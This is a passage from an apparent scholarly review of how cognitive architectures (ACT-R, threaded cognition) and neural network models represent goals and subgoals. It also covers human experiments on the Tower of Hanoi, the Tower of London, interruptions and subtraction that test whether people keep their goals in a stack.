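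Strengthening a goal for longer isn't always better, because once it is an old goal it will interfere with the goals that follow. The table shows the results of Altmann and Trafton's formulas for different strengthening times, assuming ten samples a second and the same amount of strengthening for every goal.

| Strengthening time per goal | New goal's peak activation | Interference level | Difference |
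|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.96 | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.51 | 1.86 | 0.65 |
| 2 seconds | 2.65 | 2.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 seconds | 2.85 | 2.55 | 0.30 |

The difference shrinks because doubling the number of samples adds 0.69 to the activation of every old goal but only half as much to that of the new one, which is twice as old by the time strengthening ends. Strengthening for half a second gives the new goal the clearest lead at first. But a goal with so few samples soon falls below the retrieval threshold, the minimum activation at which ACT-R can retrieve a memory. The model would then become unable to retrieve its current goal several seconds before the next one arrived. Altmann and Trafton conclude that one to two seconds of strengthening is about right for this puzzle.

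The simulation strengthens the goal without calculating this optimum. It creates copies of the goal, each taking two 50-millisecond rule firings, and ACT-R merges identical copies into a single, stronger memory. At intervals, the simulation tests whether it can retrieve the goal, and it stops strengthening after two successful retrievals in a row. The test is strict to allow for later fading.

#### Why an old goal needs a cue

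A suspended goal is normally less active than the goals the model has formed since, because it is older. In ACT-R, it must receive extra activation from cues before the model can resume it. Cues are items in the model's current focus that are linked to the goal in memory.

Anderson and colleagues give an equation for this effect. A memory's total activation is its base-level activation, which reflects past use, plus a contribution from each cue. If the model concentrates on a single cue, the contribution is typically about 2 − ln(f), where f is the number of memories linked to the cue. A cue linked only to the suspended goal adds 2, raising the goal's activation from 1.84 to 3.84. A cue linked to the suspended goal and two others adds only about 0.9 to each. A good cue is therefore linked to few memories besides the one to be retrieved.

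ACT-R links a cue to a goal only if the cue is in focus when the model samples the goal. The cue must therefore be available before the model suspends the goal, and again when it is time to resume the goal. Altmann and Trafton apply this to telephone calls. In the seconds between the first ring and the start of the conversation, a person can connect the unfinished task with something that will still be there after the call.

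In the Tower of Hanoi, the disks themselves can act as cues. A solver who plans to move disk 3 to peg B has to look at disk 3 while forming the goal. Later, moving disk 2 away uncovers disk 3 and draws attention to it, which helps the solver retrieve that goal. Much of the order in which goals are retrieved therefore comes from the board, rather than from how the goals are stored, as it did with the stack.

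The cues don't always retrieve a useful goal. The simulation stores one goal for each disk when it makes a plan, but disk 2 has to move twice before disk 4 is free. If the simulation retrieves 2:C the second time, it finds disk 2 already on peg C. In that case, a special rule shifts attention to the next larger disk.

This design makes an agent's goals harder to read than a stack does, because the model's memory mixes pending goals with finished ones and leftovers from earlier puzzles, with no label to tell them apart. To predict which goal will direct behaviour next, an observer also needs to know each goal's activation and the cue in focus, and even then noise can make the prediction wrong.

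### One current goal and a place for intermediate results

In 1999, Altmann and Trafton had proposed a compromise in which architectures would keep a stack but limit it to two elements, so that modellers could use it to direct attention and support learning but not to store a task's goals. ACT-R's developers went further and left room for only one goal.

ACT-R 5.0, which Anderson and colleagues described in 2004, has separate modules for functions such as vision, hand movements, declarative memory and goals. Each module communicates with the production rules through one or more buffers, which the *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* compares to scratch-pads. A buffer holds only one memory chunk, so the goal buffer holds one goal, and a rule that sets a new goal replaces the old one, as Salvucci and Taatgen explain in *Threaded Cognition* (2008).

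In the 2004 version, the goal module tracked both the model's intentions and its partial results, such as the sum of the tens digits. Later versions have an imaginal buffer for partial results. When a model solves 8x − 5 = 7, for example, the goal buffer can record that the model is doing algebra by undoing one operation at a time, while the imaginal buffer holds the intermediate equation 8x = 12. Laird's comparison of the architectures, which draws on the 2020 ACT-R manual, lists both buffers among those used by models that interact with the outside world.

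Laird also lists what a rule can do to a buffer's contents: create a memory chunk, change part of one, or clear it. There is no push or pop. To work on a subgoal and then return to its parent, a model has to go through several steps:

1. A rule puts the subgoal in the goal buffer. The parent goal moves to declarative memory, where it starts to lose activation.
2. When the model has finished the subgoal, a rule requests the parent by describing part of it, such as "a goal about disk 3".
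3. The memory module searches for matching memory chunks and puts the most active one in the retrieval buffer, provided its activation is above the threshold.
4. Another rule copies this memory chunk into the goal buffer.

The parent goal's activation affects both the chance of retrieving it and how long retrieval takes. Anderson and colleagues give the probability that a memory is above the threshold as 1/(1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s)), where A is its activation, τ is the threshold and s is the amount of noise, typically about 0.4. A goal at the threshold has a 50% chance of being retrieved. The chance is about 92% one unit above the threshold and about 8% one unit below it. Retrieval takes about 0.35 seconds at the threshold and about 0.13 seconds one unit above it.

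If no matching memory chunk is active enough, the status of the retrieval buffer changes to "failure". Rules can test this status but can't alter it, and ACT-R doesn't create a subgoal to handle the failure. The modeller has to decide what happens next, with rules that might repeat the request, look for a better cue, or work out the goal again from the state of the puzzle. Without such a rule, the model may stop. Soar can't lose a suspended task through a failed retrieval, because it keeps the superstate in working memory for as long as the substate exists.

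Retrieval can also return the wrong goal without producing a failure status. If noise makes the goal 3:C from an earlier puzzle more active than 3:B, the memory module returns 3:C as a successful retrieval. The goal buffer then shows which goal the model is following, but not that the model has resumed the wrong one.

Modellers can still build a hierarchy by storing the parent's name in each subgoal. Anderson and Scott Douglass did this in a 2001 model of the Tower of Hanoi that had no goal stack. Because the model uses the name to request a specific goal, it may fail to retrieve the parent but never retrieves a different goal by mistake. Altmann and Trafton objected that this leaves out interference, one of the basic causes of forgetting. An advantage of stored names is that they show a reader which goal serves which.

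Modellers can also avoid some of the limits on working memory. Laird notes that many ACT-R models have extra buffers for particular tasks, such as storing intermediate results in language processing. How much a model has to store in declarative memory therefore depends on the modeller as well as the architecture.

Anderson and colleagues were also unsure whether a single goal structure was right. Brain scans had shown several regions responding to the number of subgoals in a task, and the researchers raised the possibility that separate goal modules manage different aspects of a person's internal state.

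### Several goals at once

People often pursue two unrelated goals at once, such as driving and dialling a phone. With one goal in the buffer, a model can do this only by switching between goals or by merging both tasks into one. Salvucci's model switched between goals in a queue, so a second task sometimes had to wait even when the first was only waiting for a movement to finish. Taatgen's model merged the tasks into a single goal, which was more efficient but made it difficult to learn or perform either task separately.

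Other models had special control rules for particular pairs of tasks. Salvucci and Taatgen doubted that people rely on such rules, because someone used to washing dishes and to doing mental arithmetic can combine the two at the first attempt.

Their joint theory, threaded cognition, extends ACT-R by allowing the goal buffer to hold a set of goals. A rule can add a goal without replacing the others, and can remove the current goal once the model has completed it. All the processing that serves one goal forms a thread.

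Salvucci and Taatgen compare this to a cook with several orders. Fish can bake while pasta boils, but a cake that needs a different temperature has to wait for the oven. A dish may also have to wait for the cook if another needs attention at the same moment. In ACT-R, the cook corresponds to the system that fires production rules, which fires one rule at a time and takes 50 milliseconds for each. The modules for vision, hearing, memory and movement work in parallel, but each handles one request at a time.

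The threads share modules without a supervisor to schedule them. Each thread starts using a module as soon as it needs it and the module is free, and releases it as soon as it has used the result. If two threads each have a rule ready to fire, the one that fired a rule less recently goes first, so neither can keep the other from running.

The table shows the steps a practised person goes through in doing two tasks that start together. The person presses a key according to where a symbol appears on a screen and says a word according to the pitch of a tone.

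| Time in milliseconds | Rule that fires | What another module is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | Screen task: look at the symbol | Hearing detects the tone |
| 50–100 | Tone task: identify the pitch | Vision identifies the symbol |
| 135–185 | Screen task: press the key | Hearing identifies the pitch |
| 220–270 | Tone task: say the word | The hand presses the key |

Neither task delays the other, because they never need rules to fire at the same time. If both required a key press, the tone task would have to wait until the hand was free. New tasks are harder to combine because the model keeps retrieving their instructions from declarative memory, which can handle only one retrieval at a time. Practice reduces this conflict as the instructions turn into rules.

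Threaded cognition solves a different problem from the stack. The stack kept a chain of goals, each serving the one below it, whereas the active goals in threaded cognition have no built-in order or parent-subgoal links. Salvucci and Taatgen suggest that a complex task such as driving might consist of separate threads for watching the road and controlling the car. Both threads serve safe driving, but the set of goals alone doesn't show this. The theory also has no built-in way to give an urgent goal priority. Salvucci and Taatgen accept that people sometimes plan how to divide their time, and would model this with an additional supervisory thread.

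In *A Model of Distraction using new Architectural Mechanisms to Manage Multiple Goals*, Taatgen, Katidioti and colleagues use PRIMs 2.0, an architecture derived from ACT-R, to combine several active goals with Altmann and Trafton's idea that goals fade. To solve 5x + 2 = 12, their model has four active goals: read the equation, transform it, do the arithmetic and give the answer. Each goal has its own activation, which decays unless the model retrieves the goal again.

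The goals influence the model's actions indirectly, by passing activation to stored instructions, which resemble production rules. The model carries out the most active instruction whose conditions hold. Perception can also activate instructions, so a video playing beside the equation can make the model look away between two steps of the calculation, even though none of its four goals involves the video.

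## The view that behaviour can be hierarchical without stored goals

Soar and ACT-R both keep a record of unfinished tasks, Soar in its chain of substates and ACT-R in memories that a model may later retrieve. Many psychologists assume that people keep a similar record. In *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, Badre and Desrochers (2019) describe a person who keeps the goal of making coffee in mind while setting and carrying out subgoals such as grinding the beans and pouring the water.

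On a rival view, people can behave in this orderly way without storing a hierarchy of goals. The order could come from their surroundings, from what they have learned to do in each situation, or both.

### Rebuilding goals from the display

In 1991, the cognitive scientists Kurt VanLehn and William Ball argued that people often rebuild a forgotten goal from what they can see, a process they called goal reconstruction. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver who has forgotten every subgoal but still knows that the tower belongs on peg C can look at the board and rerun the goal-recursion algorithm from the largest disk. This produces the same goals that a stack would contain.

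Someone who did this before every move would make the same moves as a stack program while storing only the final goal, but would take longer, because they would have to work through the disks again each time.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made a broader criticism in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She watched people struggle with a photocopier whose help system treated their actions as steps in a plan. The system went wrong when people acted for reasons its designers hadn't foreseen. Suchman argued that people use plans to prepare for an activity or to explain it, but that plans don't determine what they do in detail. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids from the bank, but has to respond to the current once on the water. This is a good argument against treating a plan as a program for behaviour, but it doesn't show that the canoeist has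 no stored goal, because the aim of getting safely to the bottom still determines which responses make sense.

In 1987, Philip Agre and David Chapman put similar ideas into a program called Pengi. It played a video game by reacting to its current situation, without making a plan, and it identified objects by their role at that moment, for example as the block it was pushing.

People can choose their next action just by looking at the world only if the world shows everything that matters. Coffee looks the same after sugar has been stirred in, so a person relying on sight alone couldn't tell whether to add any. The person has to remember whether the sugar has been added, which leaves open whether that memory has to take the form of a goal.

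### A network that makes coffee and tea

In 1951, the psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out that the same action can occur in many different sequences, so the last action alone doesn't determine the next one. A common solution to this problem was a hierarchy of schemas, stored units that each represent a familiar sequence of actions. In Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice's 2000 model, a schema for making coffee activates schemas for subtasks such as adding sugar, which in turn activate single actions such as tearing and pouring. Goal nodes control how activation flows from one level to the next.

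Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, tried to produce the same behaviour without schemas or goals. They used a recurrent neural network, in which simple units pass activation to one another through weighted connections, some of which form loops. One group of input units describes the object the network is looking at, and another describes the object it is holding. These feed 50 hidden units, which feed 19 output units, one for each possible action. The activation of unit j depends on the activations aᵢ of the units connected to it and the weights wᵢⱼ of those connections:

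aⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ))

Each hidden unit also receives the activations of all hidden units from the previous step. Those activations reflect the step before that, so traces of earlier events can persist.

Some of the network's actions select the object it looks at, and others act on that object. Botvinick and Plaut took this idea partly from Agre and Chapman. To add coffee, the network looks at the packet, picks it up, pulls it open, looks at the cup and pours. After each action, a small simulation of the kitchen updates the objects and supplies the network's next input.

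The training set had four versions of making coffee. All four began with the coffee grounds and ended with drinking, but the sugar could come from a packet or a bowl and be added before or after the cream. The set also had two versions of making tea, which included the same sugar subtasks but no cream. A further 267 single-step examples showed which actions were plausible with each combination of objects. Some sequences included an instruction to make coffee or tea, but only on the first step.

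Throughout training, the network received the correct input for each step, whatever action it had just produced. A learning procedure compared its output with the correct action and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. Botvinick and Plaut stopped training after 20,000 passes through the training set. They then let the network act on its own for 300 runs, and it made no errors. In the 100 runs without an instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times, always following one of the six sequences it had learned.

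### How the hidden units keep track of the task

No unit in the network represents making tea or adding sugar. To find out how the network kept track of its place in the task, Botvinick and Plaut treated the activations of the 50 hidden units at each step as a point in a 50-dimensional space, and plotted the path of these points in two dimensions.

When the network added sugar from a packet, its activity followed almost the same path whether it was making coffee or tea, but the two paths were slightly displaced from each other. Botvinick and Plaut call this shading. The pattern of activity contained information about the current step and, in its small displacement, about the larger task. The pattern during the cream subtask also differed according to whether the network had already added sugar, which wasn't visible in the cup.

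Botvinick and Plaut also showed that the shading of the hidden pattern affected what the network did. At the end of the sugar subtask, the correct action in tea-making is to put down the spoon, while in coffee-making it can be to look at the cream carton. They kept the visible scene constant and gradually changed the hidden pattern from the one for tea to the one for coffee. The network's preferred action changed from putting down the spoon to looking at the carton.

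The hidden pattern causes behaviour, so by that standard it is a faithful record of the task. It is not very easy to interpret, because a researcher must compare it with patterns from runs in which the task is already known. It shows the context of an action, which isn't necessarily a goal.

A second experiment tested a case that Botvinick and Plaut thought difficult for schema hierarchies. A waiter makes drinks for three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls respectively. A single schema for adding sugar can't represent the differences between the three versions of the task, while three separate schemas wouldn't capture how much the versions have in common. After retraining, the network performed all three versions correctly, and the activity of its hidden units was very similar for the steps they shared.

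### What happens when noise disrupts the network

People make slips in familiar tasks, especially when they are distracted. Botvinick and Plaut simulated distraction by adding random noise to the network's hidden units after each action. With a little noise, most errors occurred where one subtask ended and another began, and the network usually performed a complete subtask at the wrong time. It might add sugar twice, leave it out, or put cream in tea. They also retrained the network with different proportions of tea and coffee making. The odds of putting cream in tea were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee, 0.07 when they had been equally common, and 0.15 when coffee had been five times as common. People also tend to slip from a rarer task into a more frequent one.

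The hidden patterns showed signs of some errors before they happened. In runs where the network later added sugar a second time, its pattern drifted during the cream subtask towards the one it normally had before adding sugar. The drift usually passed the halfway point several steps before the mistake. It did not affect the network's actions until the cream was finished and the next step depended on whether sugar was already in the cup.

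The two patterns were also most alike in the middle of the cream subtask. Botvinick and Plaut therefore predicted that a brief distraction there would cause more errors at the next transition than a distraction just before that transition. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed this with people who were interrupted while repeatedly making coffee. This is the best evidence for the network as a theory of human memory, because the prediction came before the experiment and isn't obvious.

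With more noise, the network's action sequences began to break up within subtasks. The table shows the proportion of actions that fell outside any completed subtask.

| Variance of the noise | Actions outside a completed subtask |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 3% |
| 0.30 | 11% |
| 0.40 | 42% |
| 0.50 | 58% |

Botvinick and Plaut compared this with action disorganisation syndrome, in which brain damage makes it hard to carry out everyday tasks. In one patient, about half of all actions fell outside completed subtasks a month after the disorder began, and the proportion gradually declined as the patient recovered. The network matched patients' errors less closely in other respects. Omissions made up 77% of its errors at a noise level of 0.20, compared with roughly 30–40% of patients' errors across several studies. But the share of omissions grew as the network made more errors,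 just as it is larger in severely impaired patients than in mildly impaired ones.

### Cooper and Shallice's defence of goals

Botvinick and Plaut presented these results as a challenge to schema hierarchies, and they named ACT-R and Soar among the models that give explicit goals a central role. They argued that a system has to know where a sequence begins and ends before it can store a schema for it, but people sometimes recognise those boundaries only because they already know the sequence. They also objected that Cooper and Shallice's model needed one kind of disruption to produce omissions and another to produce repetitions, whereas noise in the hidden units of their own model produced both. Cooper and Shallice's model also did not reproduce the rising share of omissions, and it needed special additions to reproduce the repetition of a whole subtask after another had intervened.

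They also questioned whether routine behaviour always has a definite goal. The goal of cleaning the house depends on whether someone is just tidying up or expecting a visit from their mother, and the goal of taking a walk is hard to name.

Cooper and Shallice (2006) replied in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, which compared the two models and defended the traditional assumption that schemas and goals help to cause behaviour. They read Botvinick and Plaut as reducing both to by-products of routine action, and concluded that a model without schemas and goals can't explain how flexible people are.

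Their own model shows what a goal contributes. A goal node for sweetening the coffee connects to every schema that would achieve it, such as using a packet or using a bowl. If the bowl is empty, a packet will still achieve the goal. If someone else has already sweetened the coffee, the goal is met and neither schema needs to run. Botvinick and Plaut's network associates situations with actions but does not represent what an action is for. It therefore has no general basis for substituting one means for another or skipping a step that is no longer needed.

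Botvinick and Plaut could point out that their network did use the packet and the bowl interchangeably, but they had trained it on both, each with sugar added before cream and after it. They added that similar networks can learn on their own that two sequences are equivalent and combine them in new ways, but their main evidence was an unpublished observation by Botvinick.

The evidence that the network could pursue a result is also weak. Botvinick and Plaut noted that it kept sipping until the cup was empty, as if checking whether it had reached a goal. But the drinking subtask always had two sips in training, so a network that had merely learned to sip twice would do the same. Skipping a completed step is even harder for the network. Both drinks began with a cup of clear water, so it was never trained to start with a cup that already contained coffee with cream. Its response would depend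 on how closely the situation resembled those in its training, so it might or might not leave out the cream.

Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of the network for matters of principle, underestimated what recurrent networks can compute, and partly misdescribed how the two accounts relate. The second objection is the most important, because even if a network with 50 hidden units can't skip an unnecessary step, a larger one with more varied training might learn to. Cooper and Shallice (2006) replied in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, which ended the exchange without settling it.

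If a larger network did learn to skip and substitute steps in situations absent from its training, it might have developed an internal pattern that functions as a goal. The dispute would then be about whether goals need dedicated units or can emerge from training. Researchers now investigate the second possibility in much larger networks. Botvinick and Plaut had already accepted that people sometimes have explicit goals, and suggested adding units to represent desired states. They disputed the claim that all routine behaviour depends on such goals.

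### Later models and experiments

Several later models combined a learning network with goals. Nicolas Ruh, Cooper and Denis Mareschal argued in *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* that Botvinick and Plaut's training method was implausible and that their network couldn't account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour. They proposed to solve both problems with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards without a teacher supplying every correct action. In *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities* (2009), they then presented a recurrent network that could learn routines and interact with a system for deliberate control.

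This work led to the model that Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal described a few years later in *The Goal Circuit Model*. The model has several routes to action, and explicit goals guide its behaviour while a routine is still new. With practice, the network needs less guidance from them, though deliberate control can still intervene. If people work this way, an action's dependence on a stored goal changes with learning, so the question of whether people store goals has no single answer even for one task.

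Experiments on people have mostly supported some role for goals. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, a Rice University thesis, reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to changed circumstances, and their choices depended on more than which steps had usually occurred together. It models the task in ACT-R with an approach based on Cooper and Shallice's. The finding is a problem for a theory that relies entirely on learned sequences, though adapting to a change may also involve the deliberate control that Botvinick and Plaut left out of their model.

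Botvinick himself later worked on hierarchical reinforcement learning, which gives subgoals a definite role. A learner can select either a single action or a whole routine. Each routine has starting conditions, stopping conditions and its own way of choosing actions. Reaching a routine's subgoal can produce an internal reward even if the main task isn't finished. Botvinick, Yael Niv and Andrew Barto applied this framework to human behaviour in 2009.

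Two years later, José Ribas-Fernandes, Botvinick and their colleagues tested the hierarchical account with a game in which players steered a truck to collect a package and deliver it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped farther from the truck without changing the total length of the trip. A learner that tracked only the final delivery would have no reason to react, but the players' brain activity changed, as the account predicted. This suggests that people track progress towards a subgoal separately from progress towards the main goal. But the players were told to collect the package, so the study doesn't show that subgoals remain active in a routine as familiar as making coffee.

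Habit researchers have a similar disagreement. In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) say the central question is how much habitual behaviour depends on learned stimulus-response links and how much on representations of goals. They argue that other researchers have dismissed the goal-based explanation too easily.

### An experiment that could separate the two views

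Researchers who study animal learning usually distinguish goal-directed actions from habits by changing how much the animal wants the outcome, or whether the action still produces it, and seeing if the behaviour changes. An experiment on routines could test a single subgoal in the same way.

People would first practise an unfamiliar task, such as mixing imaginary ingredients on a screen, until they could do it quickly. Making coffee wouldn't be suitable, because nobody knows what an adult has already learned about it. The researchers would train a recurrent network without goal units on the same sequences. Then, without warning, they would present a trial in which the result of one subtask was already visibly in place, which had never happened during practice. In another trial, the usual tool would be missing, and the only substitute would be a tool people had used for the same purpose in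 a different task.

If routines depend on stored goals, people should skip the completed subtask and use the substitute at the first opportunity. If routines depend only on learned context, people should do what the trained network does, which could be to repeat the subtask or stop partway through. A control trial would change the display just as noticeably without achieving any subgoal, to check whether people skip steps merely because something looks odd.

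The main difficulty is that people may notice the change and think about it, and both sides accept that deliberate thought can use explicit goals. A second task, such as counting backwards, would make it harder to do either, and the researchers would also time each action. Skipping the step after a long pause would be compatible with both views. If people skipped it at their usual speed while counting, and the network didn't skip it, that would be strong evidence that goals help to control even well-practised routines.

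## Whether people keep their goals in a stack

If people stored their goals in a stack, they could resume an old goal as quickly as a recent one, and an interruption would delay them only for as long as it lasted. Psychologists have tested these predictions mainly with the Tower of Hanoi and a related puzzle, the Tower of London.

### Move times in the Tower of Hanoi

Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere (1993) had people solve four-disk and five-disk problems on a computer and recorded the time between moves. They varied the starting and finishing positions so that nobody could memorise a sequence of moves. They also hinted that it helps to get the larger disks into place first, which steered people towards goal recursion. The table shows the average times on four-disk problems that people solved in the minimum of 15 moves.

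| Move | Seconds | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | Plan how to free disk 4 |
| 9 | 6.6 | Plan how to free disk 3 |
| 13 | 5.4 | Plan how to free disk 2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | Clear two disks out of the way |
| 3, 7 and 11 | 2.8, 2.4 and 2.9 | Clear disk 1 out of the way |
| Even-numbered moves | 2.0 to 2.5 | Make the only move that doesn't shift disk 1 again |
| 15 | 2.0 | Put disk 1 in its final place |

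The long pauses come where a solver using goal recursion has to make a new plan. Four disks are out of place at move 1, three at move 9 and two at move 13. If making a move takes about two seconds, planning takes about 7.7, 4.6 and 3.4 seconds at these points, or 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per disk. The five-disk problems show the same pattern, with pauses of 14.9 seconds before move 1 and 9.0 seconds before move 17, when the largest disk is already in place.

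Anderson and colleagues took these times as evidence that hierarchical goals can control what people do. They noted that suitable instructions more or less guarantee that people will use such goals on this puzzle. They also said the pauses might merely reflect the puzzle's logical structure, and suggested using puzzles in which the same structure is less obvious.

Anderson and Lebiere's 1998 stack model reproduces the times closely. When it has to plan, it spends 560 milliseconds encoding each disk that is out of place, a figure they estimated from the data. The model can carry out the top goal on its stack immediately on even-numbered moves, but on moves such as 3 and 5 it first has to push one or more subgoals, which adds a little time.

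The goal-activation model, which stores goals as fading memories, accounts for 99% of the variance in the four-disk times and 95% in the five-disk times. Altmann and Trafton acknowledge that the stack model fits the times equally well.

The times don't show which model is right, because both models use goal recursion and therefore pause at the same moves. During a pause, the goal-activation model strengthens the new goal so that it can retrieve it later, whereas the stack model's encoding step produces nothing the model later uses. Altmann and Trafton reasonably prefer an explanation in which the pause has a purpose. The times also come only from perfect solutions, which leaves out most of the occasions when somebody might have forgotten a goal.

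Altmann and Trafton used move times to test whether people remember their goals or rebuild them from the board. They switched off goal retrieval in their simulation, so it had to plan again from the largest out-of-place disk unless a simple rule of thumb gave it the next move. On four-disk problems, the simulation became noticeably slower than people only at move 5. On five-disk problems, it was much slower than people on at least four moves, and the variance it explained fell from 95% to 52%.

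This suggests that people remembered some of their goals, because they moved faster than a solver who had to keep replanning. But Altmann and Trafton had fitted the simulation with retrieval switched on. A model designed from the start to rely on the board might do better than one whose retrieval was switched off afterward.

### Errors on the same puzzles

The stack model always solves the puzzle in the minimum number of moves because its stack cannot lose or confuse goals. In the goal-activation model, random noise sometimes makes the wrong goal most active, and the model leaves the shortest path. After fitting their model to the move times, Altmann and Trafton ran it 2,000 times with the same settings to predict how many moves people would need.

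| Average number of moves | Four disks | Five disks |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution | 15 | 31 |
| Stack model | 15 | 31 |
| Goal-activation model | 17.7 | 50.6 |
| People | 19.2 | 53.5 |

The goal-activation model correctly predicts that people will make mistakes much more often on the larger puzzle, where they have more goals to remember. Its total move counts are within 10% of the human ones, but the match is less close for extra moves alone. On four-disk problems, the model makes 2.7 extra moves and people make 4.2. On five-disk problems, the figures are 19.6 and 22.5. The result is still impressive, because Altmann and Trafton set the model's timings without using the error data.

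A supporter of the stack could add other sources of error to the model. For example, people might misread the board, abandon goal recursion on problems they find hard, or choose a bad subgoal and remember it perfectly. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* (2016) develops a model of this kind for the three-disk puzzle. It treats the puzzle as a search for a path through 27 possible positions and gives each position a probability of being a useful subgoal. The model reproduces people's difficulty with moves that seem to lead away from the solution. The errors refute the stack model as it stands, but they don't show that all the extra moves come from forgetting.

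### The cost of retrieving an older goal

In 2001, Anderson and Douglass looked for forgetting more directly by examining the points in 15-move Tower of Hanoi problems where people had to return to an earlier goal. People were slower at these points, especially if they had formed the goal longer ago, and they were more likely to forget older goals. The time needed to store a goal explained very little of the variation in move times.

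Anderson and Douglass concluded that goals fade like other memories and that ACT-R didn't need a separate goal stack, even a fallible one. They also thought that people make no special effort to prepare a goal for later and accept the difficulty of retrieving it. Altmann and Trafton disagree on this point, because in their model people have to strengthen a goal and link it to a cue before suspending it.

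*Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) tested both accounts by interrupting people in the middle of a plan. In this version of the puzzle, the solver moves five disks of equal size but different colours among three pegs to copy a target arrangement, with no more than three disks on a peg. Hodgetts and Jones chose problems with a single shortest solution of six moves, told people to plan the moves in advance, and interrupted them after the third move.

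In the first experiment, the computer interrupted 20 students with questionnaires about their mood. The fourth move took 2.65 seconds without an interruption, about 4.9 seconds after a six-second interruption and about 6.1 after an 18-second one. A stack would have returned the planned move immediately after either interruption. Telling people how long the interruption would last didn't change how long they prepared for it or how fast they resumed, so they don't seem to have rehearsed a goal more when they expected a longer delay.

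The content of the interruption also mattered. In the last experiment, every interruption lasted nine seconds, and the computer hid the target while people made their moves, so they had to work from memory.

| What 27 students did for nine seconds | Seconds to make the next move |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 1.99 |
| Looked at a blank screen | 2.84 |
| Did four simple sums | 5.17 |
| Did one difficult sum | 6.80 |

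Neither model fully explains this pattern. Anderson and Douglass's model includes forgetting over time but not interference from other goals, so it doesn't explain why a difficult sum does more harm than easy ones. The goal-activation model includes interference, which depends on the number and strength of other goals in memory, but one difficult sum was more disruptive than four simple ones. Hodgetts and Jones suggest that a demanding task may use up a limited supply of activation that would otherwise help maintain the suspended goal.

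Alternatively, people may be slow to switch their attention back from difficult arithmetic, whatever they have to remember. To test this, Hodgetts and Jones also presented sums between two puzzles, when people had no unfinished plan. The difficulty of these sums did not significantly affect how long people took to plan the next puzzle. This makes the switching explanation less likely, though planning a whole puzzle takes much longer than making one move, so a delay of a second or two would be harder to detect.

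The interruptions slowed people down without making them less accurate, perhaps because Hodgetts and Jones had deliberately chosen easy problems. Earlier studies of interruptions had produced conflicting results. Tony Gillie and Donald Broadbent found in 1989 that arithmetic interruptions did not measurably harm performance on a computer shopping task, whether they lasted 30 seconds or nearly three minutes. Hodgetts and Jones think such studies missed the disruption because they measured performance over the whole task, when people had time to catch up. In an earlier paper, *Interrupting Problem Solving*, they had found that an interruption is more disruptive near the beginning of a problem.

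### Cues before and after an interruption

The goal-activation model predicts that people will resume a task faster if they can link the suspended goal to something they will see again after the interruption. Hodgetts and Jones tested this in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006), using the same puzzle and mood questionnaires. People resumed faster when the questionnaire appeared in a corner of the screen than when it covered the puzzle.

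They might have benefited because they could see the puzzle throughout the interruption. A second experiment therefore added a condition in which the puzzle froze for two seconds before the questionnaire covered it. People in this condition resumed as quickly as when the puzzle had stayed in view, and faster than when the questionnaire had covered it immediately, although nobody had told them to use the two seconds for rehearsal.

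A later experiment in the series changed the colours of the disks during the interruption but kept the number on each peg the same. People took longer to resume. If people kept their goals in a stack, they wouldn't need cues, so neither the pause nor the colours should matter. Anderson and Douglass's model doesn't account for these effects either, because it includes no role for cues and assumes that people don't prepare.

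People also spent about 20 seconds planning at the start of a puzzle, much longer than they took to resume one. Hodgetts and Jones infer that people retrieved their old goals instead of planning again. This is plausible, but replanning the last three moves should also take less time than planning all six.

How much people store also depends on how easily they can look things up. In *Paying the price works*, Morgan and Patrick (2013) made it harder to view the target arrangement in a four-disk Tower of Hanoi. People then planned more in their heads, solved the puzzle more efficiently and coped better with interruptions. The same person might therefore rebuild goals from the display in one version of a task and remember them in another.

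Ulrich Mayr and Steven Keele reported in 2000 that people find it harder to return to a task they have just left than to one they left earlier. Altmann and Trafton admit that their model predicts the opposite, since a recent goal has had less time to fade from memory. They point out that a stack doesn't explain the effect either.

### Goals out of order

The Tower of Hanoi can't show whether people are free to choose among their pending goals. The solver can't move a large disk until the smaller ones are out of the way, so anyone who uses goal recursion has to deal with the newest goal first. Testing this freedom requires a task in which people could complete the goals in several orders.

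VanLehn, Ball and Kowalski (1989) studied written subtraction in *Non-LIFO Execution of Cognitive Procedures* ("LIFO" stands for "last in, first out"). They recorded each pen stroke on an electronic tablet while third-grade pupils in California solved about 13 problems each. Of the 26 pupils whose data survived equipment failures, eight sometimes worked in an order that a stack wouldn't allow.

The usual way to solve 534 − 278 is to finish each column before starting the next. One pupil instead did all the borrowing first, then wrote the answers from left to right. On this problem, the pupil would borrow for the units column and then for the tens column, leaving both unfinished, before writing 2, 5 and 6. With a stack, writing the units answer would be the newest goal after the first borrowing, so the pupil would have to do that before turning to the tens.

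The pupils switched between methods. One used the standard order on four problems, the borrow-first order on four, another unusual order on two, and a mixture on two more. A stack could handle a different procedure, with one goal for all the borrowing and another for all the answers, but learning that procedure would not explain the switching. VanLehn and colleagues tried several explanations that kept the stack, and found that each needed implausible extra assumptions. They could explain almost all the variation by assuming that pupils choose among their pending goals using preferences, such as "borrow before processing a column", and that a few of the eight pupils' preferences were missing or slightly wrong.

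VanLehn and colleagues selected pupils with unusual or unsystematic errors because they wanted to study what happens when a procedure breaks down, so eight out of 26 isn't an estimate of how common it is to work on an older goal before the newest one. But even a few clear cases count against the claim that human memory always forces people to take the newest goal first.

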